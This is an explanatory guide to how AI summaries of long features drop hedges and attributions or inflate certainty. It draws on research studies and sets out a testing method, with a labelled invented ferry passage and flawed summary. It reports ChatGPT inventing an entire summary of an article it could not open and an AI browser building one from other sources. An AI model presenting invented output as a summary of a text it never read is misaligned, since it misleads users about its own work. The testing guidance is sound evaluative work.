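# What AI summaries of long articles lose or change, and how to check them

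## What a summary of a long article should keep

An AI summary is a short version of a text, written on request by a language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge can summarise the news page a reader has open. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, lists summarising and question answering among the dominant newsroom uses of generative AI, and its examples include Ask FT at the Financial Times and Echo at the New York Times. Summaries usually keep an article's names, dates and events, but they less reliably keep who made a claim and how sure anyone was of it.

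Researchers wrote that three in four participants in a study "perceived the advertisements to breach at least one alcohol-specific rule" of an advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, paraphrased this to say that the participants "identified" the advertisements as violating the code, which presents their opinion as fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this and similar cases, including a sentence on the happiness of new parents in which "may be" became "is". These are paraphrases of single research sentences, not summaries of magazine features, but features also depend on words like "perceived" and "may be" to qualify their claims.

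A hedge limits how firmly a writer makes a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "in some cases". An attribution shows that a claim comes from a particular person or body rather than the article itself. "Participants perceived" is both a hedge and an attribution. Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a claim sounds between source and summary. It is called certainty inflation when the summary makes the claim sound more certain.

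### What a feature does that a news report does not

A news report puts its main claim first and its details in descending order of importance, a layout journalists call the inverted pyramid. They follow it so consistently that researchers rely on it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) took a news story's main statement from its headline and first two sentences.

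The first two sentences are less reliable as a summary of long-form journalism, meaning features, profiles, investigations and essays of several thousand words, because they may only describe a scene. For example, a profile of a man who founded a chain of clinics might open in an empty waiting room without explaining why it is empty. The founder then gives a long, engaging account of his career, which former colleagues dispute. The writer mentions his famous modesty, but ironically, having just counted the portraits of him in the lobby. The last paragraphs describe an old ledger that undermines his account.

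A summary can get each of these devices wrong. The founder's version takes up the most space, so the summary may present it as the plain history of the clinics. The colleagues' view of why he left is an interpretation, meaning a judgement about what facts mean, why something happened or what someone intended. If the summary doesn't attribute that view to them, it presents it as fact. It may also present the modesty as a character trait. If it leaves out the ledger, it reports the position that the writer spent five thousand words refuting.

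Common measures of good writing do not help here. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) scored US political articles and their browser summaries for clarity, giving lower scores to texts that were circuitous or kept important details until late. The summaries were clearer for 80.3% of the unclear articles. That is surely a gain for a report on a budget vote. But the profile of the founder would score badly for a delay its writer intended, and a summary that revealed the ledger in its first line would count as an improvement.

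### How a language model makes a summary

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the article and an instruction, it uses patterns from a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible token is to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it selects a marker that means "stop". A setting called temperature controls how often it selects a token other than the most likely one, which is one reason the same article can produce two different summaries. The article affects the summary only by changing the token probabilities, and this basic procedure has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the article.

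The classic way of training a summariser shows why this matters. Engineers collect articles with summaries written by people, and adjust the model so as to raise the probability it gives to each human-written word. For an article D and a reference summary of words s₁ to sₙ, the quantity to raise is

log p(s₁ | D) + log p(s₂ | D, s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | D, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

This sum has no term for agreement with the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a text can conflict with its source and still get a fairly good score. Replacing the article's "may be" with "is" changes only a word or two, and the sentence reads just as well. The training examples can make the problem worse. Maynez and colleagues used opening sentences by BBC journalists, which often contained true details missing from the rest of the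 article, so training a model on them encouraged it to add details too.

*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) describes a later shift from models built only for summarising to general language models that follow instructions. These models have broader training but still write one token at a time. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that models of the GPT-4o generation still added material that the source did not support.

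All of this concerns abstractive summaries, which restate the source in new wording. An extractive summary copies sentences from the article, so it cannot turn "may" into "is", but it can still mislead by selection, for example by including the founder's boast and leaving out the next sentence. Chatbots and browsers mostly produce abstractive summaries, sometimes with a copied phrase or two.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

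A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. It is factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. Xia and colleagues found a summary that was factual but unfaithful. A news article gave the title of Anthony Fauci's memoir as "He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not", which is the name of a chapter, and the AI summary gave the book's real title, *On Call*. Repeating the mistake would have been faithful but false. The correction helps a reader who wants to know about the book, but not one who wants to know what the newspaper printed.

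In research on neural summarisation, Maynez and colleagues divided unfaithful content into intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which bring in material from outside it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document that mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contradicts the source, and one that mentions a flood adds information that the source doesn't contain.

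"Contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are plainer names that fit nearly as well, though "intrinsic" is a little wider than "contradiction". For example, one system in the 2020 study called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". The article named him and mentioned the mayoral race, but it neither supported nor ruled out the description. An unsupported addition is anything in a summary that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. When the addition implies a view or value judgement absent from the source, it is editorialization.

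In 2020, annotators read one-sentence AI summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in the article, were wrong. These figures are now out of date, since the systems were far smaller than today's.

The best evidence on how current products summarize real journalism comes from Xia and colleagues, who collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US political articles from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser in February and March 2026. A language model checked each sentence against the article, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor refuted the other 14.7%. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome the lowest,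 at 76.6%. These results are better than those the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had found when they asked AI assistants questions about the news, but that is a different and harder task.

Xia and colleagues regard most of the remaining faults as minor, and for political news they may be right. Only 9 of the 880 sentences were outright inventions. But the article did not fully support 163 sentences in the sample, and about seven in ten of those had one of three faults: 51 gave a claim to the wrong person or group, 37 overstated or over-read something the article implied, and 27 had inexact wording. In a long feature, much of the meaning depends on who makes a claim, how strong it is, and how it is worded.

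### Loss that misleads

A 200-word summary of a 6,000-word feature has to leave out about 97% of the words. It can drop descriptive details, such as what a waiting room looked like, and most of a founder's childhood. An omission is misleading if it would give someone who reads only the summary a false belief about what the writer reported, who made each claim, or how firmly they made it. Other omissions are legitimate, even when they remove passages that readers would enjoy.

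The closest published version of this test concerns headlines. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write down what a person would conclude from a news preview (the headline and its picture) and then from the whole article. They counted a preview as misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially on the nature or implications of the event, even when every stated fact was correct. In one example, the preview presents an immigration operation as a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article is about public worry that the operation was sweeping up ordinary immigrants. Human annotators checked the labels and agreed with more than 94% of them, but the team had already removed the hard cases by discarding every preview on which its two labelling models disagreed.

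Li and colleagues also found that the harm usually came from a local problem, such as missing background, and seldom from a wholesale change in framing (what the summary stresses and in what terms), so leaving out one sentence can be enough to mislead. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, similarly defines a message as misleading to the extent that it encourages an interpretation that departs from the one the evidence and context support, even if its individual statements are true.

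A case from Xia and colleagues shows where the test gets difficult. An article on financial markets mentioned the Sensex and the Nifty, and the summary called them Indian benchmarks. This is true, but it wasn't in the article, so by a strict count it is an unsupported addition. The reader is led to believe, wrongly, that the journalist explained the names, but this mistake has no consequences, so the summary passes.

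An addition to a summary isn't acceptable just because it is true. Suppose the founder of the clinics had once faced a lawsuit, and the writer knew about it but left it out because the accusation was unproven. If a summary mentioned the lawsuit, the addition would be true, but readers would attribute to the writer an accusation she had decided not to make. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions from background knowledge if they were factual and improved the summary. That standard is reasonable for a sports report but risky for a profile.

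In the opposite case, an article said that Donald Trump "has made few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley or her supporters, and the summary said he had not attempted it. The summary fails, though narrowly, because "few" implies that he made some attempts. A single phone call would disprove the summary's claim, which the journalist had avoided making. The change can be defended, since "few attempts" is often a polite way of saying "hardly any" and the political picture is much the same. But the summary would fail badly if the article went on to describe one of the attempts.

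The test is less good at catching a joke that the summary leaves out. Readers who never see the joke about the founder's "famous modesty" don't form a false belief about any claim, though they get a poorer idea of what kind of article it was. The test works better when readers see the phrase and take it literally, because they then have a false belief about what the writer meant.

### How much people exaggerate

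Summaries written by people are an imperfect standard too. Based on several earlier studies, Belem and colleagues say that people exaggerate around 30% of the scientific findings they pass from one outlet to another.

Research on press releases has produced similar figures. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 health-related releases issued by leading British universities in 2011 with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. They graded statements by how strongly they implied cause, from drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, through "is linked to" it, "might increase" the risk and "can increase" it, to "increases" it. The main claim was stronger than the paper's in 33% of releases about correlational research. Of the releases about animal or laboratory studies, 36% exaggerated how far the results applied to humans, and 40% of releases gave more direct advice than the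 paper did. Journalists mostly followed the press office, overstating a cause in 81% of news stories when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not.

In a replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) examined press releases from 2014 and 2015. They found that 27% overstated causes and 21% overstated relevance to humans. The figure for advice rose to 51%, but they doubted their own measure, which would count a press officer's sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration. They also cite a finding that readers do not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase". This matters for the test above, because moving up the ladder to a stronger phrase does not always change what readers believe.

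The baseline also depends on who measures it. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, asked people with degrees in the relevant fields to compare findings as stated in papers and in news articles. Certainty rose in 33.0% of the pairs, and the news version was more general in 42.5%. Certainty sometimes fell as well, and the raters agreed only moderately. Belem and colleagues used a language model to judge science news from the same underlying collection, and found that certainty shifted in either direction in just 23.9% of pairs. When language models rewrote the findings as news, the figure with the same judge was between 44.3% and 75.3%. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, since the journalists had different aims and information.

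People can do better than 30%. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked at summaries of medical articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. Summaries of the same articles by models from 2023 to early 2025 had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, compared with the experts' summaries.

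## Preparing a test: the articles, the summaries and the list of what must survive

Most studies of what summaries distort have used news reports, research papers and press releases. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of current language models on magazine-length features, so an editor or reader who wants to know how a system handles them has to run their own small test.

The nearest attempt at such a test is JournalismAI's *Connecting users to quality journalism with AI-powered summaries* (2020), part of a project at the London School of Economics. Editors from five media companies tested summarising tools on articles of up to 6,000 words. They wrote their own summary of each article first, then rated the machine's on a five-point scale. Some background articles from the German magazine Der Spiegel opened with a scene, and the tools focused on the scene and missed the main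 point. But these tools mostly copied sentences, and the makers of the main one designed it for news stories of 600 to 1,500 words, so we can learn little about today's chatbots from the ratings. Writing the human summary first is still a good idea.

### A precedent from council meetings

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and her colleagues ran a more systematic test for *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). They used transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. For each meeting, they gave every tool three prompts for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500, and ran each prompt five times, producing 120 summaries per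 meeting. They compared these with their own human-written summaries for accuracy, invented material, how much information survived and how much the results varied between runs.

At 200 words, every tool except Gemini did better than the human writers. They included more facts and invented almost none. At 500 words, the tools included only about half the facts in the human summaries, and they invented more. People took three to four hours to write a summary, and the tools took about a minute.

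"Half" here means half of the facts that the human writers chose to include, so a tool that picked different but equally important facts would lose marks. Tangermann's article about the test on the website Futurism, *Tests Show That Top AI Models Are Making Disastrous Errors*, said instead that the tools had left out roughly half the facts in the transcripts and minutes. That is implausible, because the tools would have had to fit the other half of a three-hour meeting into 500 words.

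Schellmann's design would suit magazine features if the test also included a list of each article's qualifiers, jokes and similar details, because counting facts won't detect a missing "may" or a joke taken literally.

### Choosing the articles

A reasonable minimum is a profile, an investigation, an essay and a humorous column, because each relies on different features of the writing. Much of a profile consists of people's interpretations of other people. In an investigation, the hedges often mark the limit of what the reporter could prove. An essay relies on the order of its argument, and a humorous column on its tone. A plain news report of similar length is a useful addition, because if its summaries are just as faulty, the feature form isn't the cause.

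The articles should also be as long as the ones the system will summarize in practice. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by people with those by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For part of the study, they sorted research papers by length and had language models score summaries of them for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The human summaries, which were news articles about the papers, scored 0.26 points above the models' average for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 above it for the longest third. Research papers aren't feature articles, but a test on 1,000-word columns could easily make a system look safer than it would be on a 7,000-word investigation.

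Famous articles are a poor choice for a test. A model may have been trained on them or on discussions of them, so a correct detail in its summary doesn't prove that the detail came from the text supplied. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classic books, both from the full text and from the title and author alone. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. They usually chose those based on the full text, but for *Ulysses* they mostly chose the ones written from the title and author alone.

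For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) persuaded nine writers to share 25 unpublished short stories, so that the models would not have seen them in training. A magazine can do the same with pieces it is about to publish, after making sure the AI company won't store them or train on them. Other testers can use articles published after the model's training ended.

### Confirming that the system has the text

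In 2024 Nilay Patel, an editor at the technology site The Verge, pasted the web address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, could not open the article and invented the entire summary. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to The Verge's robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may not fetch. The file blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool, and ChatGPT should have replied that it had no access.

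Anyone checking that summary for lost hedges would have found many faults but learned nothing about how the model summarises, so the first check is whether the model had access to the article. The same problem appeared a year after Patel, when Guinzburg (2025), in *Diabolus Ex Machina*, caught ChatGPT quoting lines that weren't in the essays she had sent it.

Some systems now say when they can't open an article. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, reporters asked the standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity for a 9,000-word subscriber article from MIT Technology Review, and both replied that they couldn't access it. But when the reporters asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to summarise an article in PCMag, whose parent company was suing OpenAI, it assembled a summary from tweets, syndicated copies and other outlets' coverage. A summary like this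 is harder to detect than Patel's because much of it may be true, even though its wording and emphasis come partly from people who wrote about the article.

It is safest to paste in the full text or upload it as a file. To check that the model received all of it, the tester can supply the same text in a separate conversation and ask for the first sentence, one from the middle and the last, word for word. The conversation should be separate because the answers would otherwise become part of the text from which the model writes its summary. Correct answers prove only that the text arrived. Fu and colleagues found that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete even though the model had the whole poem and room to write more.

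### Fixing the length and the prompt

A fair comparison needs summaries of equal length, because a 150-word summary may not have room for a phrase like "according to two former colleagues" that would fit in a 400-word one. Models don't reliably keep to the length requested. When Subbiah and colleagues asked for about 400 words, GPT-4 averaged 502 and Claude 2.1 averaged 373. Those models are old, but in *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, all the models except Gemma 3 still ran well over the intended length. The tester should count the words and decide in advance what to do with a summary that misses the target by more than, say, 10%. It's fine to run the same prompt again, but not to keep running it until a good summary appears.

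The evidence on how to word the prompt is mixed. Schellmann's team got its highest accuracy ratings with the plainest request, "Give me a short summary of this document." Liu and colleagues found a small advantage for detailed instructions. Human raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 74% of the time when the models had a one-sentence prompt, and 68% when they had detailed instructions. For a first test, "Summarise this article in 200 words" is a sensible choice because it resembles what most people type. The prompt shouldn't mention hedges or attribution. Telling the model to preserve them might help, but the tester can measure the effect only by comparing the results with summaries made without that instruction.

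Because summaries of the same article vary, each article needs several, each from a new conversation with the same prompt. Schellmann's team used five, as did Fu and colleagues. A second attempt may well restore a hedge that is missing from one summary in five, but it is unlikely to restore one that is missing from all five. The tester should keep all five summaries and record the model's exact name, the date and any settings, since companies update their products often.

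### Commissioning a human summary

The word limit causes some losses. If a good editor can't fit the second half of an essay's argument into a 200-word summary either, its omission should count less against the model.

Liu and colleagues offer a useful procedure. They recruited 81 people through an online platform to write 120 new summaries, gave them the same prompts as the models, allowed two hours per summary and banned AI tools. Raters saw the human and machine summaries in random order and did not know that people had written any of them. The material ranged from Chinese web novels to European laws but included no magazine features. Depending on the material, the new human summaries scored 0.32 to 0.45 points higher than the models' average on a five-point scale for faithfulness. The models scored slightly higher on coherence. A rater who gives one overall mark may therefore favour the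 smoother summary over the more faithful one, which is a good reason to check specific items.

The person who writes the human summary of a feature should know features well and should not see the machine summaries or the item list. One human summary per article is enough to show what is possible in 200 words, though not what people usually achieve. Before anyone starts checking, a colleague can remove the names from all six summaries and shuffle them.

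### Making the item list before reading a summary

The item list, drawn from the article alone, sets out the hedges, attributions, turns of argument and jokes that the tester will look for in the summary. A reader who begins with the summary tends to check its sentences against the article one by one, which catches false statements but not omissions. Subbiah and colleagues met this limit when they asked writers to highlight errors in summaries of their own stories, because the writers couldn't highlight a plot point that the summary had left out. Reading the summary first may also influence how someone reads the article. A person who has just read that a founder is modest may not notice that the article's writer was joking.

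The tester should read the article once without marking it. On the second reading, they mark each hedge and the claim it limits, each interpretation and the person who holds it, each point where the writer changes direction, and each joke. Beside each mark, they note what a careful reader would believe at that point.

A long feature can easily produce a hundred marks, far too many for a 200-word summary. Perhaps fifteen or twenty should stay on the list. These are the marks attached to claims that a short summary would probably include, and those whose loss would mislead readers. Some must appear in any acceptable summary, but most, such as the colleagues' view of why the founder of the clinics left, matter only if the summary covers their subject.

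Ideally, a second person makes a list independently, and the two people settle their differences before reading any summaries. If the article's writer is available, they can say what was a joke. After that, the list is final, because adding an item when a summary gets something wrong would bias the count against the system. The list can't include unsupported additions, since they aren't in the article. Finding them requires checking each phrase of the summary against the article.

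### An invented passage, its item list and a flawed summary

The following passage is fiction, written in the manner of a magazine feature.

> On the morning the ferry stopped, eleven people stood on the slipway at Harrow Point with their shopping. Dorothy Pell, who had run the boat for thirty-one years, came out and told them the engine was dead. In 2019 the county council had halved her subsidy, and the cut may have delayed repairs. Pell believes it was revenge for her campaign against the bridge. I put this to the council, which replied with four hundred uninformative words. Tom Arkwright, who looked after the engine, says Pell stopped caring about the boat the winter her husband died. He told me this kindly, in his shed, while looking for the engine log on a shelf. I had spent a week on the island thinking the council was to blame, but the log shows that in 2017, two years before the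 cut, an inspector told Pell to replace the engine within twelve months. Her signature is at the foot of the page. She appears to have told none of her passengers.

The passage is short enough for its list to include everything of the relevant kinds.

| Item | In the passage | What a summary must do |
|---|---|---|
| First hedge | The cut "may have delayed repairs" | If it connects the cut with the repairs, present the connection as possible |
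| Second hedge | Pell "appears to have told none of her passengers" | If it mentions her silence, leave it uncertain |
| First interpretation | Pell believes the cut was revenge | If it mentions revenge, give this as Pell's belief |
| Second interpretation | Arkwright says Pell stopped caring about the boat | If it mentions this, give it as Arkwright's explanation |
| Joke | The most informative word in the council's statement was "Regards" | Leave it out or keep the irony, but don't report it as a friendly message |
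| Reversal | The inspector's instruction came two years before the cut | Include it, and make clear that it weakens the case against the council |

Here is a flawed summary of the passage, also invented, with its sentences numbered for reference.

1. Ferry operator Dorothy Pell ended her 31-year service after the county council halved her subsidy in 2019, which delayed vital repairs.
2. The cut was revenge for her campaign against the bridge, although the council has since sent its regards.
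3. Pell stopped caring about the boat, which she called her "second marriage", when her husband died.
4. In 2017 an inspector had told her to replace the engine, a warning she hid from her passengers, and the island has now lost a beloved lifeline.

The summary fails on all six items and includes a quotation that Pell never gave, although its names, dates and numbers all match the passage. Someone who read only these four sentences would probably blame the council, as the writer did before seeing the log.

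## Checking hedges: are uncertain claims still uncertain?

The flawed summary stated both of the ferry passage's hedged claims as facts. Such changes are easy to miss because the people, dates and events are still there. A reader can find these changes by comparing how firmly the article and the summary state each claim.

### Five kinds of hedge and how they disappear

Modal verbs such as "may", "might" and "could" are probably the easiest hedges to lose, since a sentence is grammatical and slightly shorter without them. In one example Belem and colleagues collected, the original finding was that a strong social media presence "may be more important" to a fashion model than a contract with a top agency. A language model rewrote this as "can matter more".

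Weak reporting verbs, such as "suggests", "appears" and "believes", are easy to drop because the clause they introduce can stand alone. "The records suggest that the inspector came twice" becomes "The inspector came twice". In one radiology report from the same study, the outline of a heart "appears top normal in size", which was rewritten as "The heart is a normal size." If the verb also showed whose view it was, the summary loses that too, which is an attribution error.

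Limits of scope state who, where, when or how many. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. According to its abstract, two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In the summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The original claim had no "may", but it had separate phrases for the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and the summary left out all three.

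Summaries tend to make uncertain claims sound more certain. A radiologist described a cloudy area on a lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and a model rewrote this as "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Summaries can also make a stated probability vaguer. If an engineer in a feature gives a bridge a 40% chance of opening on time and the summary says "the bridge may open late", the claim is still hedged, but the reader no longer knows how likely the engineer thought a delay was.

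Conditions begin with words like "if" and "unless". Suppose the ferry article had said, "If the council restores the subsidy, the boat could run again by spring." A summary might keep only the second half. A search for missing hedge words would find nothing wrong because "could" is still there, but readers would no longer know that the forecast depends on the subsidy.

Features also quote people, who hedge differently in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with summaries by Qwen2, a small model from 2024. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "kind of", "maybe" and "I feel that", fell from about 46 per thousand words in the transcripts to 9 in the summaries. Formal hedges like "possibility" became more common, but rose much less than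 conversational hedges fell. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were not simply more confident.

Another model then judged which videos were misleading. It accepted 32 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when it read the summaries, but only one when it read the full transcripts. Wake and colleagues don't attribute this to the missing hedges alone, because the summaries had also lost emotional and social language and gained technical terms. Feature writers usually cut hesitations from quotations, so a "kind of" that remains may well be deliberate.

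### How often models change certainty

The most detailed measurements come from Belem and colleagues, who published theirs in June 2026. They treat the certainty that a text expresses as a number c between 0 and 1. For a source x and a model's rewrite y, the change in certainty is

δ = c(y) − c(x).

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ.

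Measuring c directly was difficult. An older automatic tool scored each sentence separately and gave almost full marks to anything fairly firm, with 0.997 for a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 for a version saying they "strongly support" it. The team therefore estimated δ by having a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side. The texts were labelled only Text A and Text B, and the model chose from five answers, ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, because a text's position can affect a model's choice. If the two answers differed only in strength, the team used the milder one. If they pointed in opposite directions, it counted the pair as a tie.

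To check the judge, 129 people compared how certain the two sentences were in 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 for agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for a group of readers on this question.

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they were uncertain. Five models paraphrased each sentence, rewrote the research findings as if for the New York Times, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed, and the number of times it rose for each time it fell.

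| Model | Research, paraphrased | Research, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, for patients | Rises per fall, research | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
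| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

News-style rewriting had the highest rates, especially for Claude and Gemini. Both used science-journalism phrases such as "Scientists have" and "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' "We find". Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The models raised certainty most often in the most tentative research sentences, and all except GPT-5.4 nano made between half and three-quarters of those sentences more certain.

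The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and the full GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1% of its rewrites and lowered it about twice as often, so a tester who looks only for raised certainty would miss most of that model's changes.

The rates also include slight shifts in certainty. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. This lower rate is probably the better guide to how often a reader would end up with a different belief. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

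A model rewriting a single sentence doesn't have to leave anything out, so these results may not apply to summaries. The team also tested whole documents, including summaries of 500 research abstracts. Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge could match with the source, and it rose 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as it fell. For X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed. No human raters checked the matching, and the abstracts averaged about 250 words, far shorter than a feature article.

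Repeated rewriting can make claims sound more certain than a single rewrite does. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased X-ray sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". With research sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a summary it has already written is asking for a second round, so the tester should always compare the final version with the article.

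*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested summaries of longer texts, using 1,200 hospital and pathology documents that averaged 572 words. A list of cue words was used to extract 9,184 pairs of a cue and the condition it applied to, such as "possible" and "pneumonia". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then summarised the documents for a clinician taking over the patient. The summaries mentioned only 50% to 55% of the conditions. Of those mentioned, 43% to 46% kept the original level of certainty, 38% to 42% became definite statements, and about 2% became more doubtful.

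More than a third of the pairs were plain denials such as "no pneumonia", so these figures don't measure hedges alone. The extraction was also imperfect, as human reviewers accepted 82% of a sample. Even so, the study supports the view that summarising makes claims firmer much more often than weaker, at least in this kind of writing. When the same models rewrote the documents for patients, they kept the original level of certainty even less often, in 34% to 39% of cases.

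### Findings that turn into general rules

A summary can also overstate a claim by making it apply to more people. Suppose a feature reports that three nurses at one hospital said they had skipped their breaks, and the summary reads "nurses skip their breaks". This is a generic statement, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no "some", "most" or number to limit it. Generic statements are ambiguous, and this one could mean some nurses, most or all.

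Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this change in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote between early 2024 and March 2025, 4,300 of research abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it was generic, described a past result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Depending on the prompt, so did 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, 46 to 87 of DeepSeek's and 76 to 93 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Subtracting the 20 gives the study's main result, that these three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

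For the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' digest (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this odds ratio does not mean that the models' summaries contained 4.85 times as many broad conclusions. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

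Under the study's strict definition, a conclusion counts as broader if the abstract says that surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers and the summary says that it "is associated with" fewer. That is defensible in medicine, where the past tense ties a result to the patients in the trial. But many people summarise any text in the present tense out of habit, so some of these changes may not mislead anyone. Many of the broader conclusions also kept a "may" or "suggests", so the study measured how widely the claims applied more than how certain they sounded.

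Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) later tested how readers interpret such statements. In *Generics in science communication*, they showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in generic, past-tense or hedged form. The participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones, and hedged versions 0.30 lower, so the wording moderately changes what readers believe. Participants also found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generic ones, and the hedged versions slightly less credible.

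Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generic statements more narrowly than laypeople did, so an expert who checks a summary may not notice how broad its claims sound to laypeople. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions and rated the statements as both more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical finding. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that" and 6% chose the generic statement with no qualifier, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement in 52% of its runs.

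Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 summary study directly on newer models. Belem and colleagues' test on abstracts comes closest. In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21.0% of the matched claims and had the strongest overall tendency toward greater certainty of the five models. This doesn't contradict the earlier result for Claude, because a claim can become more certain without becoming broader. But it is a good reason not to rely on Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to choose Claude for faithful summaries.

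### Do temperature and prompts help?

Peters and Chin-Yee also advise setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. In their data, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues got the opposite result for certainty. With research sentences, greedy decoding increased distortion by 9% to 20% compared with sampling at a temperature of 1, and most of the extra changes made claims sound more certain.

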